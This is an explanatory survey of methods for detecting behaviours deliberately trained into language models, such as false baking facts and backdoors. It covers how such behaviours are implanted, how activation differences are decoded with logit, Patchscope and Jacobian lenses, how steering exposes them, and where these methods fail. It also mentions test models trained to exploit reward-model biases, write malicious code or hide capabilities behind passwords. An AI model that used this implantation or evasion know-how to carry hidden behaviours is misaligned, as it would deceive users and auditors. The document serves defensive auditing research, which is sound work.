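# Methods for detecting implanted behaviours in finetuned language models

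## What an implanted behaviour is and what a detector has to work with

An implanted behaviour, or quirk, is something people deliberately train into a language model, such as a false belief, a preference, or a fixed reply to a secret phrase. Researchers implant quirks to test methods for finding them. They want these methods because someone could upload a modified copy of a public model with a hidden harmful behaviour that never appears in ordinary use, and because ordinary training can produce unwanted behaviour that nobody planned.

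One much-used example is a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, on which Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models in *The Model Organism Lottery*. The false facts say to bake a cake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) for 45 minutes, and to use frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla, and olive oil and vinegar in place of sour cream or buttermilk. Boiling water is added at the last stage of mixing. The finished cake should go straight into the freezer, but should also be served warm within 20 minutes. One version, built on the open OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters, gave the implanted falsehood in 30.6% of its answers to 435 baking prompts and in none of its answers to 1,000 general prompts. The unaltered model's rates were 3.2% on the baking prompts and zero on the general ones.

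Anyone who asks this model about cakes a few times will notice the behaviour, but an examiner with no reason to think of cakes could spend a day asking about history, code and medicine and see nothing odd. Asking the model outright is worth trying but unreliable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) told models with implanted false facts that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what it was. The models seldom named it in a single reply. Asking about "surprising" beliefs worked much better, because the training documents happened to use words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does. A more careful writer of the documents would have removed that clue.

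### What happens inside the model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token enters as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and from information at earlier positions in the text, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, written $h_{\ell,t}$, is an activation. After the last layer, the model's output layer converts the vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

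The weights are the numbers that define all these computations. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, whereas the activations come out new each time. Finetuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, changes the weights, and through them it can change the activations on any text at all, including text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the same text through both models and subtract:

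$$\delta_{\ell,t} = h^{\text{finetuned}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{reference}}_{\ell,t}$$

This is the activation difference. The reference model is the one without the implanted behaviour, usually the model from which the finetuning started.

### Trigger and reaction

Szablewski and colleagues split a quirk into a trigger, which is the context that brings it out, and a reaction, which is what the model then does. For the cake model, the trigger is a question about baking and the reaction is to state a false fact. Their two other quirks are a preference for Italian dishes in conversations about food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They define the quirk expression rate as the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the reaction. The 30.6% above is one such rate.

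An implanted behaviour is usually called a backdoor when its trigger is secret and the model behaves normally without it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, list triggers that range from one rare string to a broad condition, such as a topic or a reference to events after the model's training data ends. The reactions in their survey include a fixed sentence, answers steered towards a topic, and compliance with harmful requests. A rare string is hard to find because the number of possible strings is enormous, but a topic is easier because an examiner may come across it by chance. Some quirks, such as flattering users, hardly need a trigger and will appear in many conversations.

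### How researchers implant a behaviour

**Transcript distillation** trains a model on example conversations that show the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, a collection of test models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had another model act out the behaviour and kept 3,000 conversations that clearly showed it. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would behave normally on most inputs, and trained only on the assistant's side of each conversation.

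**Synthetic document finetuning** trains a model on generated documents instead of demonstrations. To implant a false fact, Slocum and colleagues start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), comes up with ideas for specific ones, writes them, and critiques and revises the drafts. This produces about 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per topic. The target model trains on them as ordinary text, and what it learns carries over to very different tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Sheshadri and colleagues implant dispositions in the same way, using documents that report fictional evaluations of a fictional model, and then tell the trained model that it is the one in the reports. Anthropic also uses the technique outside test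 models. Its Alignment Science Blog describes synthetic documents as one of three steps in aligning Claude, alongside demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The two answers in each of Szablewski and colleagues' cake pairs differ only in a single false fact, so the training signal contains very little else.

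All of these routes normally start from a finished chat model. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a method closer to how a behaviour might arise in practice. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the team could rerun OLMo's own DPO stage from the checkpoint before it, with a small part of the data changed. For the Italian-food quirk, they rewrote the preferred answers in existing pairs about food, roughly 1.2% of the dataset. For the cakes, they added new pairs, about 2.4% of some 378,000. The model then learns the quirk along with everything else it learns in that stage. Data mixing approximates this with less compute by adding unrelated text to the quirk data, often in equal amounts.

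### What a detector may have

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. The table gives typical uses of each kind of access, with and without a reference model.

| Access | Suspect model alone | Suspect and reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box) | Chatting; writing the first words of the model's answer for it | Sending the same prompts to both and comparing the answers |
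| Output probabilities (grey-box) | Looking for continuations with unusually high probability | Finding tokens that finetuning made more likely |
| Activations (white-box) | Translating raw activations into words | Translating activation differences into words, or steering with them |
| Weights (white-box) | Classifying the model with a detector trained on many labelled models | Analysing the difference between the two sets of weights |

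Methods in the right-hand column are called model diffing. *Diff Mining*, for example, is a grey-box method that compares the two models' logits on ordinary text and collects the tokens whose logits finetuning raised or lowered. Deeper access does not guarantee more detailed findings. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) recovered specific implanted facts from output probabilities in many models for which an activation-based method revealed little more than the topic.

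A finetune of a public model has an obvious reference model, the public model itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger or the reaction and has never seen the training data. Many older backdoor defences require more, such as the poisoned training set or the output the attacker was aiming for. A laboratory examining its own newest model is less likely to have a reference model because, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, many frontier models have no natural counterpart that lacks only the behaviour in question.

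### Altered, trained on what, and doing what

A method might show that the cake model differs from the public release, that its finetuning data was about baking, or that it recommends 450°F when a user asks about cakes. Studies often count all three as detection, but the first two would also be true of a model finetuned on correct recipes.

The easiest question is whether a model was altered, since anyone with a reference model can compare the weights. Knowing that the weights changed reveals little about any hidden behaviour, though, and even the pattern of changes can be misleading. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how strongly a finetune changed a layer's response to each token in the vocabulary. Two unrelated, harmless finetunes of the same model largely agreed on which tokens stood out, with a correlation of 0.78. The paper proposes that every finetune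 of a given model amplifies the same directions from the original model. A token is therefore suspicious only if it stands out more than it does in a set of clean finetunes.

An investigator can identify what a model was trained on in more or less detail. In the grading scheme of Minder and colleagues, an investigator who names the topic of a false-fact model gets 2 points out of 5, and needs particular facts, such as the 450 degrees, to get more. Brzozowski and colleagues are stricter and require two to four exact names, numbers or mechanisms for a 4. In their results, models trained on five unrelated sets of false facts kept producing the same fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented her, and the finetuned models had learned her along with the facts. An investigator who finds her has learned something true about the training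 data, but it doesn't help identify what the models get wrong.

An auditor usually wants to know what the model does and under which trigger, and finding that out takes a different kind of check. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger in the weights, ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise during finetuning, but only running the model with that phrase in the prompt can show whether it triggers any behaviour.

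### Why researchers use models with a known answer

All of these checks require someone who already knows what was implanted in the model. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models trained to carry a known behaviour so that others can test detection methods on them. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. The behaviours that worry researchers most, such as deception or deliberate underperformance on tests, are hard to study from outputs alone, and they come with no known answer to check a detector's findings against, as a baking quirk does. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms with 14 behaviours because earlier work had supplied only a handful, too few for general conclusions about which tools help. Szablewski and colleagues instead made many variants of a few quirks, using a different training recipe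 for each variant of the same quirk.

When the implanted behaviour is known, there are two ways to grade a detection method. In blinded scoring, an investigator (a person or an AI model) who hasn't been told the behaviour guesses it from the method's output, and a judge who knows it grades the guess. In unblinded scoring, the judge looks directly at the output, such as a list of 100 tokens, and marks the items related to the behaviour.

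Unblinded and blinded scores can differ widely. Minder and colleagues show a token list for a cake model with "culinary", "masterful" and the Korean word for "art" near the top. A judge who knows about the cakes will count "culinary" as a hit, but an investigator who doesn't might reasonably conclude that the model was finetuned on restaurant reviews. Unblinded scores are easy to compute and fine-grained, and they establish that a trace exists, but they depend on knowledge that no real auditor has. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who rank methods by how high a word chosen in advance appears in the output, describe their score as "a yardstick for comparing methods and not a detector". Blinded scores are closer to the real task, but they also depend on the rules. In AuditBench, the investigator may submit ten guesses and succeeds if any one is right.

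### Why narrow finetuning is different

Most model organisms come from narrow finetuning, which means training on data about one thing. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn against treating the result as a small-scale copy of AI companies' training on a broad mixture of data and tasks. Narrow data leave most of the model's behaviour unconstrained, so it can develop odd habits that broader training data would have suppressed. Narrow training may also push the model's internal representations towards its subject until that subject is present everywhere, an effect they call salience. They also suspect, with less evidence, that what a model learns this way is fragile and carries over poorly to related tasks. One commenter on the post, who had worked on models that hide a capability behind a password, had compared finetuning with training from scratch on a toy task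 and found the finetuned behaviour more fragile.

Salience matters most for detection. Slocum implanted false facts in models to build test cases for auditors, but the models brought the facts up in conversations only loosely connected with them. Two colleagues then decoded the models' intermediate layers into words and found the false facts there before anyone had asked a relevant question, so the test was too easy. In an example from *Believe It or Not*, a model with a false belief about the approval of an ALS drug mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing an equal amount of web text into the training data reduced such mentions. Starting every training document with a fixed tag taught the model to raise the subject mainly after the tag, which reduced the mentions further but did not eliminate them.

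Cloud and Slocum also list points against their own warning. Companies sell narrow finetuning as a product, so it is worth studying in its own right. A future model with a real tendency to scheme might also show that tendency in unrelated contexts, as happened with the false facts. And the later training of frontier models is probably much narrower than their pretraining on web text. Another commenter went further, arguing that every known technique except pretraining is narrow and that commercial models show the same defects. How widely the warning applies depends on whether this is right. On salience, at least, the evidence so far favours Cloud and Slocum, since Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after the kind of broad finetuning used to make a chat model. However, a third party who plants a backdoor in a public model would probably use narrow finetuning too, so the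 test models represent that threat fairly well.

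## Reading activation differences as words

An activation difference is a list of a few thousand numbers, which nobody can read directly. Minder and colleagues turn it into words by averaging the difference over many texts, which leaves mostly the part common to all of them, and then converting the average into a ranked list of tokens. For a model finetuned on false baking facts, words like "culinary" should rank near the top, even though the texts used for averaging have nothing to do with baking.

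### Averaging over ordinary text

The examiner takes 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, chosen without regard to the finetuning, and runs both models on the first few tokens of each. At the middle layer, she subtracts the reference model's activation from the finetuned model's at each of the first five positions. Then she averages over the samples, separately for each position:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{reference}}_{j}(x_i)\Big)$$

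Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th text, $N$ is 10,000 and $j$ is the position, while the layer stays fixed. The result is five vectors.

To see why averaging helps, suppose that finetuning gave every activation the same small push towards baking, along with other changes that depend on the text. Averaging the 10,000 differences preserves the shared push, while the other changes largely cancel because they point in many directions. If those changes are independent of one another, their average is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of their usual size, which is one hundredth here.

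Averaging also shrinks changes that occur on few texts. If one text in a thousand contains the trigger, and the finetuned model's activations change sharply there, that change enters the mean at a thousandth of its size. The mean difference can therefore show little beyond what finetuning changed on nearly all text.

Szablewski and colleagues use the same method with different settings. Their 10,000 texts are prompts with answers from a chat dataset, and they use the last three positions of the prompt and the first 32 of the answer. They did not remove conversations about food or war, so some of the text may relate to the quirks they were looking for. They read the last two layers as well as the middle one, and their scores vary greatly between layers.

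### The logit lens

The simplest decoder treats the mean difference as if it had come out of the model's last layer. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed this in 2020 for ordinary activations, under the name logit lens. It applies the model's final normalisation and then its output matrix $W_U$:

$$p^{\text{logit}}_j = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\big)$$

The output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, so the tokens at the top of the list have rows that point in roughly the same direction as the difference.

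The softmax outputs, which papers call probabilities, don't predict the next word of any text, because the model's final vector is never an activation difference alone.

The normalisation also rescales its input to a standard size, so a mean difference and the same difference made a hundred times smaller give practically the same list. The list therefore shows the direction in which finetuning moved the activations but not how far. Even a finetune that hardly changed the model produces a full ranking of tokens.

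The logit lens works only if the middle layers store a concept along the same direction that the output layer reads it from. This may not hold because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, only the last layers have to match the output matrix. Earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that suits later computations, and the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix it.

The logit lens can print the wrong word when a middle layer stores a concept differently from the output rows. For example, in a toy model with vectors of two numbers, the output row for "submarine" could be (0, 1) and the row for "Tuesday" (1, 0). The middle layer stores submarines as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1). If finetuning pushes the middle activations towards (1, 0), the logit lens compares that vector directly with the output rows and prints "Tuesday".

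Such failures occur in real models. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work by Belrose and colleagues, who found that logit lens readouts are biased towards certain tokens, become unreliable in early layers, and fail altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction. But when a model works something out in steps, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer instead of showing the intermediate steps.

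### Patchscope

Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to do the translation. The examiner gives the finetuned model a short prompt that sets up a pattern of repetition:

```
man → man
1135 → 1135
hello → hello
?
```

While the model processes this prompt, she replaces the activation at the final question mark with the mean difference, at the same layer the difference came from. The remaining layers then run as usual, and she records which tokens the model predicts next. If the inserted vector works like the content of a word, the prompt's pattern should lead the model to produce that word.

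Minder and colleagues end the prompt on the question mark, as the method's inventors did. They report that when another arrow follows the question mark, the model almost always predicts a question mark, which is why they kept the original form.

The inserted vector needs a sensible length. A difference is usually much shorter than a full activation, and the later layers were not built to receive it alone. Minder and colleagues measure the average length $\eta$ of the finetuned model's activations at that layer, leaving out the first three tokens because activations there are often abnormally long. They stretch the difference to that length and multiply it by a further factor $\lambda$:

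$$h_{\text{inserted}} = \lambda\,\eta\,\frac{\bar\delta_j}{\lVert\bar\delta_j\rVert}$$

They try 30 values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 200. A language model reads the resulting token lists in batches of ten and, from each batch, picks the value that gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings. It then chooses the final value from these picks.

This step involves a good deal of judgement. When Minder and colleagues had three different language models choose the factor, their choices correlated only moderately, at 0.46 to 0.65. Choosing the most coherent of 30 lists also tends to produce one that seems to have a theme. The original length of the difference is lost, as it is with the logit lens.

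Minder and colleagues found that the example words in the prompt affected the predictions and often appeared in them, so they ran three prompts with different examples and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three. This filter can remove "man" or "blue", which each occur in one prompt, but it may not remove the arrow, which occurs in all of them.

Patchscope avoids the main weakness of the logit lens because the later layers process the vector. In the toy example, they would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the model could answer "submarine". But they process it within an unusual prompt, where a direction may not have the same meaning as in the web text it came from. On Minder and colleagues' models, Patchscope found more relevant tokens than the logit lens did.

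### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to identify what a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. It estimates how the later layers would change the activation vector, then applies the logit lens formula to the result.

The estimate comes from derivatives. Take the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and raise one of its numbers slightly. The final vector at that position changes a little, and so do the final vectors at later positions, because attention carries information forward. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. It differs from one text to the next, so the lens uses an average over many texts $x$ and positions $t$:

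$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big]$$

where $L$ is the last layer. This is one square matrix per layer. To decode a mean difference, the examiner multiplies it by this matrix and continues as before:

$$p^{\text{Jacobian}}_j = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\bar\delta_j)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the toy example, $J_\ell$ would contain the rotation from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and "submarine" would rank first.

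The method suits differences particularly well because a derivative predicts how an output changes when an input changes slightly, and a mean difference is a change. The product $J_\ell\bar\delta_j$ therefore estimates how adding the difference to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the model's final vectors.

However, the estimate is good only for small changes and only for the average text. Later layers may use a direction differently in recipes and in contracts, and the average then blurs the two uses. A direction that affects the output only when a trigger is present may have almost no effect on the texts used for fitting, in which case the lens will barely detect it. Ostrow and colleagues, cited by Petrowitsch and colleagues, found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts.

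Another problem is that the standard implementation skips the first 16 positions of every text during fitting, because activations there have unusual statistics. Minder and colleagues take their differences from the first five positions, so combining the two means applying an average to positions it doesn't cover.

The fitting takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. Each text requires one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each number in the activation vector, so 300 passages and vectors of 2,000 numbers would take 600,000 backward passes, usually run in batches. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, while Gurnee and colleagues had used a thousand texts. A later refinement, the J++-lens, averages separately within groups of similar activations to reduce noise.

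Szablewski and colleagues fit the Jacobian lens on the reference model and combine it with the finetuned model's output matrix. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens give identical results at the last layer because there are no later layers to correct for, so their agreement there is not independent confirmation.

Gurnee and colleagues had already tried their lens on models with implanted behaviours. It produced "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model (the program that scores its answers during training), and "secretly" and "trick" for a model inclined to write malicious code. They applied the lens to raw activations on prompts that elicited the behaviour, which is much easier than applying it to an activation difference averaged over unrelated text.

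### Two scores called token relevance

All three decoders return a ranked list of tokens for every position. To compare models or methods, researchers need to reduce these lists to one number. Both teams use an unblinded language model judge to mark each token as relevant or irrelevant. They call the result token relevance but calculate it differently.

Write $r(v)=1$ if the judge marks token $v$ as relevant and $r(v)=0$ otherwise. Minder and colleagues take the share of relevant tokens among the top 20 and report the position where it is highest:

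$$S_{\text{share}} = \max_j\;\frac{1}{20}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }20\text{ at }j} r(v)$$

Szablewski and colleagues add up the probabilities of the relevant tokens among the top 100 and average over the set of positions $P$. They call this the mean cumulative probability:

$$S_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\;\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }100\text{ at }j} r(v)\,p_j(v)$$

| | Minder and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues |
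|---|---|---|
| Decoders | Patchscope and logit lens | Logit lens and Jacobian lens |
| Tokens judged at each position | 20 | 100 |
| Weight of a relevant token | The same for all | Its probability |
| Positions | Best of 5 | Average of 35 |
| Point of comparison | Ordinary activations of both models | Judges for other quirks |

One of Minder and colleagues' test models is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. In the Patchscope list they print for it, an arrow, almost certainly the one from the prompt, has a probability of 0.953. The words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" are also in the top ten, but their combined probability is less than 0.02.

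Three of the 20 tokens are known to be about cats, so the share by count is at least 15%, and higher if any of the tokens not printed are also about cats. The probabilities of the three words add up to less than 2%. Even if every token on the list except the arrow were about cats, their total could not exceed 4.7%, because the arrow has the rest of the probability.

The cake model built on Gemma 3 1B shows the opposite pattern. "Culinary" and "culinary" together have a probability of about 0.53, and the Korean word for "you" has another 0.40. If the judge accepts only the two spellings of "culinary", the model scores 10% by share of tokens and 53% by summed probability. On these words alone, the cat model ranks first by share of tokens, while the cake model ranks first by summed probability, with more than ten times the cat model's score. Szablewski and colleagues do not score Patchscope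 lists, so this comparison only illustrates the arithmetic, but any decoder that puts most of the probability on one meaningless token would have the same effect.

The three cat words in the top ten are unlikely to be there by accident. A vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so even a probability of 0.001 is over a hundred times what an even spread would give. For this model, the count is the better guide. But it understates the evidence when a list contains one overwhelmingly probable word that names the behaviour and 19 fragments, because the score is then only 5%.

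Taking the score from the best position, instead of averaging over positions, makes it sensitive to a trace that appears at only one position, but equally sensitive to a fluke at one position. Minder and colleagues found a likely fluke when they compared Qwen3 1.7B before and after its ordinary chat training. The judge marked seven tokens as relevant at the second position, all of them Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" and "on this basis", and none at the other four positions. The maximum is 35%, while the average over the five positions would have been 7%. Without the training data, it is hard to tell whether the phrases are related to chat training.

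Averaging can hide a strong signal at a single position. If relevant tokens took 70% of the probability at one of 35 positions and none at the others, Szablewski and colleagues' score would be 2%. Their main comparison also uses a maximum, since it reports the best of three layers.

Minder and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to judge whether candidate tokens read from the activation difference relate to the finetuning. The judge receives a description of the finetuning and the 100 most frequent tokens in the finetuning data, excluding common English ones. It classifies the candidate tokens three times in shuffled order, and a token counts only if the judge accepts it every time. Showing the judge the frequent tokens helps it recognise odd but real traces of the finetuning, but also makes the score depend on the wording of the training data, which may have little to do with what the model learned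 to do.

Of the three judges, GPT-5 mini accepted the most tokens as relevant, Claude Haiku 4.5 the fewest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With all three, activation differences produced many more relevant tokens than ordinary activations did, so the main finding does not depend on the choice of judge. But percentages from different judges should not be compared with each other.

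Szablewski and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash and give it a description of the quirk.

**Baselines.** Neither score is reliably zero for a model without the behaviour, so each team needs a baseline. Minder and colleagues decode the average activations of the reference model and of the finetuned model, without subtracting, and score the resulting lists in the same way. This identifies topics that the decoder produces regardless of the finetuning. For instance, Patchscope produces many programming words at the first position of Gemma 3 1B, even from the unmodified model. The judge counted these words as relevant to an implanted false fact about comments in computer code, so the team left that fact out of its main token comparison.

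Szablewski and colleagues estimate a noise floor by using each judge on models trained for other quirks. For example, they have the judge for Italian food score the submarine models and treat whatever it finds as error. They fit a t-distribution (a bell curve with wide tails for small samples) to these mismatched scores and set the floor at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. The floor covers mistakes by the judge, random variation in training, and vocabulary that two quirks share. Shared vocabulary probably makes the test stricter for the cake quirk, since a judge looking for baking words may well find some in a model trained to recommend Italian dishes.

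### What a high score leaves open

A score well above these baselines shows that a topic can be read from a vector. Finetuning moved the model's activations, even on unrelated text, in a direction that the decoder translates into words about cakes, cats or submarines. This is a narrower finding than the word "detection" suggests.

Because the scoring is unblinded, a high score does not show that someone who didn't know the answer would have noticed the topic. That depends partly on what the irrelevant tokens are, which neither score measures. For example, four baking words are easy to notice among 16 punctuation marks, but if the other 16 tokens were words that seem to be about chemistry, they could mislead an auditor, even though 20% of the tokens are relevant in both cases.

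Readers also cannot tell from the words what role each one plays. "Navy" might name the trigger of the submarine quirk and "submarine" its reaction, but the judge accepts both as relevant. The list doesn't show that submarines come up only when the conversation turns to the navy. It also doesn't show whether a model recommends Italian food or warns against it, since "pasta" would fit either.

Some behaviours have no characteristic words, so a list of tokens may not reveal them. Minder and colleagues also tested a model that Turner and colleagues had finetuned on risky financial advice. The list they print for it begins with "stocks", "these", "options", "investments" and "high". These words show that the subject is investing, but a model trained on sound advice might well produce the same ones. Flattery, or deliberately doing badly on a test, would be harder still to detect, because a model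 can do either in any vocabulary. Rare names are also difficult, because the lists contain single tokens and models usually split an unusual name, such as that of the ALS drug Relyvrio, into several. Both scores use only the top of the list, so they would miss a model that had learned to avoid a subject if the evidence were in the tokens at the bottom.

Finally, the score is a poor measure of how often a model shows the behaviour. Five of Szablewski and colleagues' submarine models bring up submarines in 75% to 81% of their answers to military prompts, yet their logit lens scores at the last layer range from 0.03 to 0.69. A direction can also be easy to read but have little influence on what the model writes, because decoding a vector doesn't test whether the later layers use it. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the text changes.

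## Steering a model with its own activation difference

An examiner can test whether the later layers respond to a mean activation difference by adding it to the model's activations while the model answers a question, and seeing how the text changes. People usually do this, which is called activation steering, with a vector picked to produce a particular effect, but here the examiner doesn't know what the vector will do and uses the steered text as evidence.

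### Adding the difference at every position

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues take the mean difference $\bar\delta_j$ from one early position of ordinary web text and add a scaled copy of it to the finetuned model's activations at the same layer:

$$h'_t = h^{\text{finetuned}}_t + \alpha\,\eta\,\frac{\bar\delta_j}{\lVert\bar\delta_j\rVert}$$

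Steering adds the same vector at every token position $t$ while the model generates text. As with Patchscope, $\eta$ is the average norm of the model's activations at that layer, so $\alpha = 1$ adds a vector with the norm of a typical activation.

The finetuned model's activations already include this shift, and steering enlarges it. Suppose the mean difference is a twentieth as long as a typical activation, and the examiner sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. Steering then adds ten times the original shift, so the total shift in this direction is eleven times what finetuning alone produced.

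The 20 test prompts are harmless requests on topics such as stories, hobbies and trivia. One asks for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With steering, the cat-loving model's answer included the words "here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving", and the cake model produced something called "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

Steered text can reveal more than a token list because sentences relate words to one another. For the model finetuned on risky financial advice, the token list showed only that the subject was investing. The model's steered answer to the joke prompt began "Triple the risk to make returns?" and went on to promote high-growth stocks, which shows that the training data contained risky advice.

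However, steered text, like a token list, reveals little about what triggers the behaviour. Steering adds the vector at every position regardless of the prompt, so a model finetuned on submarines may mention them in a bedtime story.

The layer also matters. When Minder and colleagues tried four depths in two small models with implanted false facts, steering worked best at the middle layer and weakened at later layers. Szablewski and colleagues found the same for their Italian-food models, but their submarine models responded better at later layers. Szablewski and colleagues therefore steer at three layers and report the best score. At the last layer, no later layers remain to process the vector, so apart from the effect of the final normalisation, it raises the logits of the same tokens at every position.

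### Finding the largest usable scale

If $\alpha$ is too small, the steered answers look like ordinary ones. If it is too large, the model produces fragments or repeats itself endlessly. Minder and colleagues look for the largest scale at which the text stays coherent, using a binary search:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 100 and try the midpoint.
2. Generate ten answers to an open-ended prompt at that scale and have a language model, GPT-5 nano, mark each as coherent or not. The scale passes if at least eight of the ten are coherent.
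3. After a pass, continue with the upper half of the range, and after a failure with the lower half. Ten rounds narrow the range to about 0.1.
4. Repeat the search on two more prompts, for five rounds each, between zero and twice the first result.
5. Use the average of the three results.

The three prompts are requests for a story, some weekend activities and a topic of conversation. The search requires 200 answers per vector, and the examiner uses none of them as evidence.

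Because the test samples only ten answers and requires eight to be coherent, a scale at which 70% of answers are coherent still passes 38% of the time. The final scale is an average across three prompts, so it can exceed the limit found for one of them. The coherence standard is also loose, as the phrase "12- Sultant Cake" soon appears in the cake text.

The choice of judge seems to matter less than the choice of model to steer. Minder and colleagues repeated the search on a subset of the models with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The scales were slightly higher with GPT-5 nano, but the two judges' results correlated at 0.93. Smaller models generally tolerated less steering than larger ones.

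### Embedding similarity

To measure how far the steered text has drifted towards the finetuning data, Minder and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a steered answer $a$ and a finetuning sample $d$:

$$S_{\text{embed}} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|D|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{d\in D}\cos\big(e(a),\,e(d)\big)$$

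Here $e$ is the embedding model (Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B), $A$ is the set of steered answers, and $D$ is a sample of 500 texts from the finetuning data. For chat data, $D$ contains only the assistant's replies.

A cosine similarity of 0.5, for example, is hard to interpret on its own, so the team calculates several others for comparison. The similarity of unsteered answers to the finetuning data is the baseline, and the similarity of the finetuning samples to one another shows what a close match looks like. They also compare steered and unsteered answers with 500 samples of ordinary chat data, to check whether steering makes text more similar to everything. Steered answers were much closer to the finetuning data than unsteered ones. None of these comparisons uses text steered with an unrelated vector, though such a vector seems unlikely to push a model towards cakes in particular.

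Calculating this score requires the finetuning data, which most auditors don't have. Researchers can use the score to check that the vector carries information about the training.

Comparing steered answers with the finetuning data can also miss the behaviour entirely. Minder and colleagues leave the cat model out of this comparison because its finetuning data consists of lists of numbers. An answer that keeps mentioning cats has almost nothing in common with those lists, although anyone reading it would immediately notice the implanted preference for cats.

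The opposite error is also possible. The cake model was trained on articles about baking, so a steered answer written as a baking article would probably score well even if it gave the correct oven temperature. The score depends on subject and format rather than on the eight specific falsehoods that make up the quirk.

### The hypothesis relevance score

Szablewski and colleagues ask instead whether someone who doesn't know the quirk can work it out from the steered text. They take the steering vector from an early position in the assistant's answers to a chat dataset, and choose its scale using the coherence judge from Minder and colleagues. They also edit the 20 test prompts to remove anything directly relevant to the quirks.

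For each prompt, the model writes six steered and six unsteered answers of up to 512 tokens. A language model acting as a blinded investigator receives all 240 answers and guesses what the quirk is, but it cannot ask the model any questions. A judge that knows the quirk then rates how well the guess matches it, from 1 to 5. The hypothesis relevance score is the average of these ratings.

To reduce noise, the team generates 16 such sets of answers for each variant and layer, gives each set to five investigators, and has three judges rate each guess. The resulting 240 ratings are not independent, since three ratings concern the same guess and five guesses rest on the same text. The confidence intervals come from a nested analysis of variance, which accounts for this grouping. But all 16 sets come from the same trained model, so the intervals don't show how much retraining the model would change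 the score.

The scale starts at 1, so a score of 1 means that no guess was any good. Scores in the middle are ambiguous. A model would score 2 if every investigator made a poor but not worthless guess, or if a quarter guessed perfectly and the rest failed completely. An auditor would much prefer the second case, because she could follow up several guesses and keep the one that proved correct.

This score could work for the cat model, since the judge needs only a description of the quirk, not the training data. An auditor could also use the investigator's part of the procedure on a real suspect model if she had a reference model. But a stronger investigator might notice a pattern in the same 240 answers that a weaker one misses, so a low score may reflect the investigator's ability as much as the content of the answers.

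### Did the guesses come from the steering?

The investigator also sees unsteered answers, which might reveal a quirk. Szablewski and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure with only the unsteered answers. Most variants scored close to 1, so their unsteered answers revealed almost nothing about the quirk.

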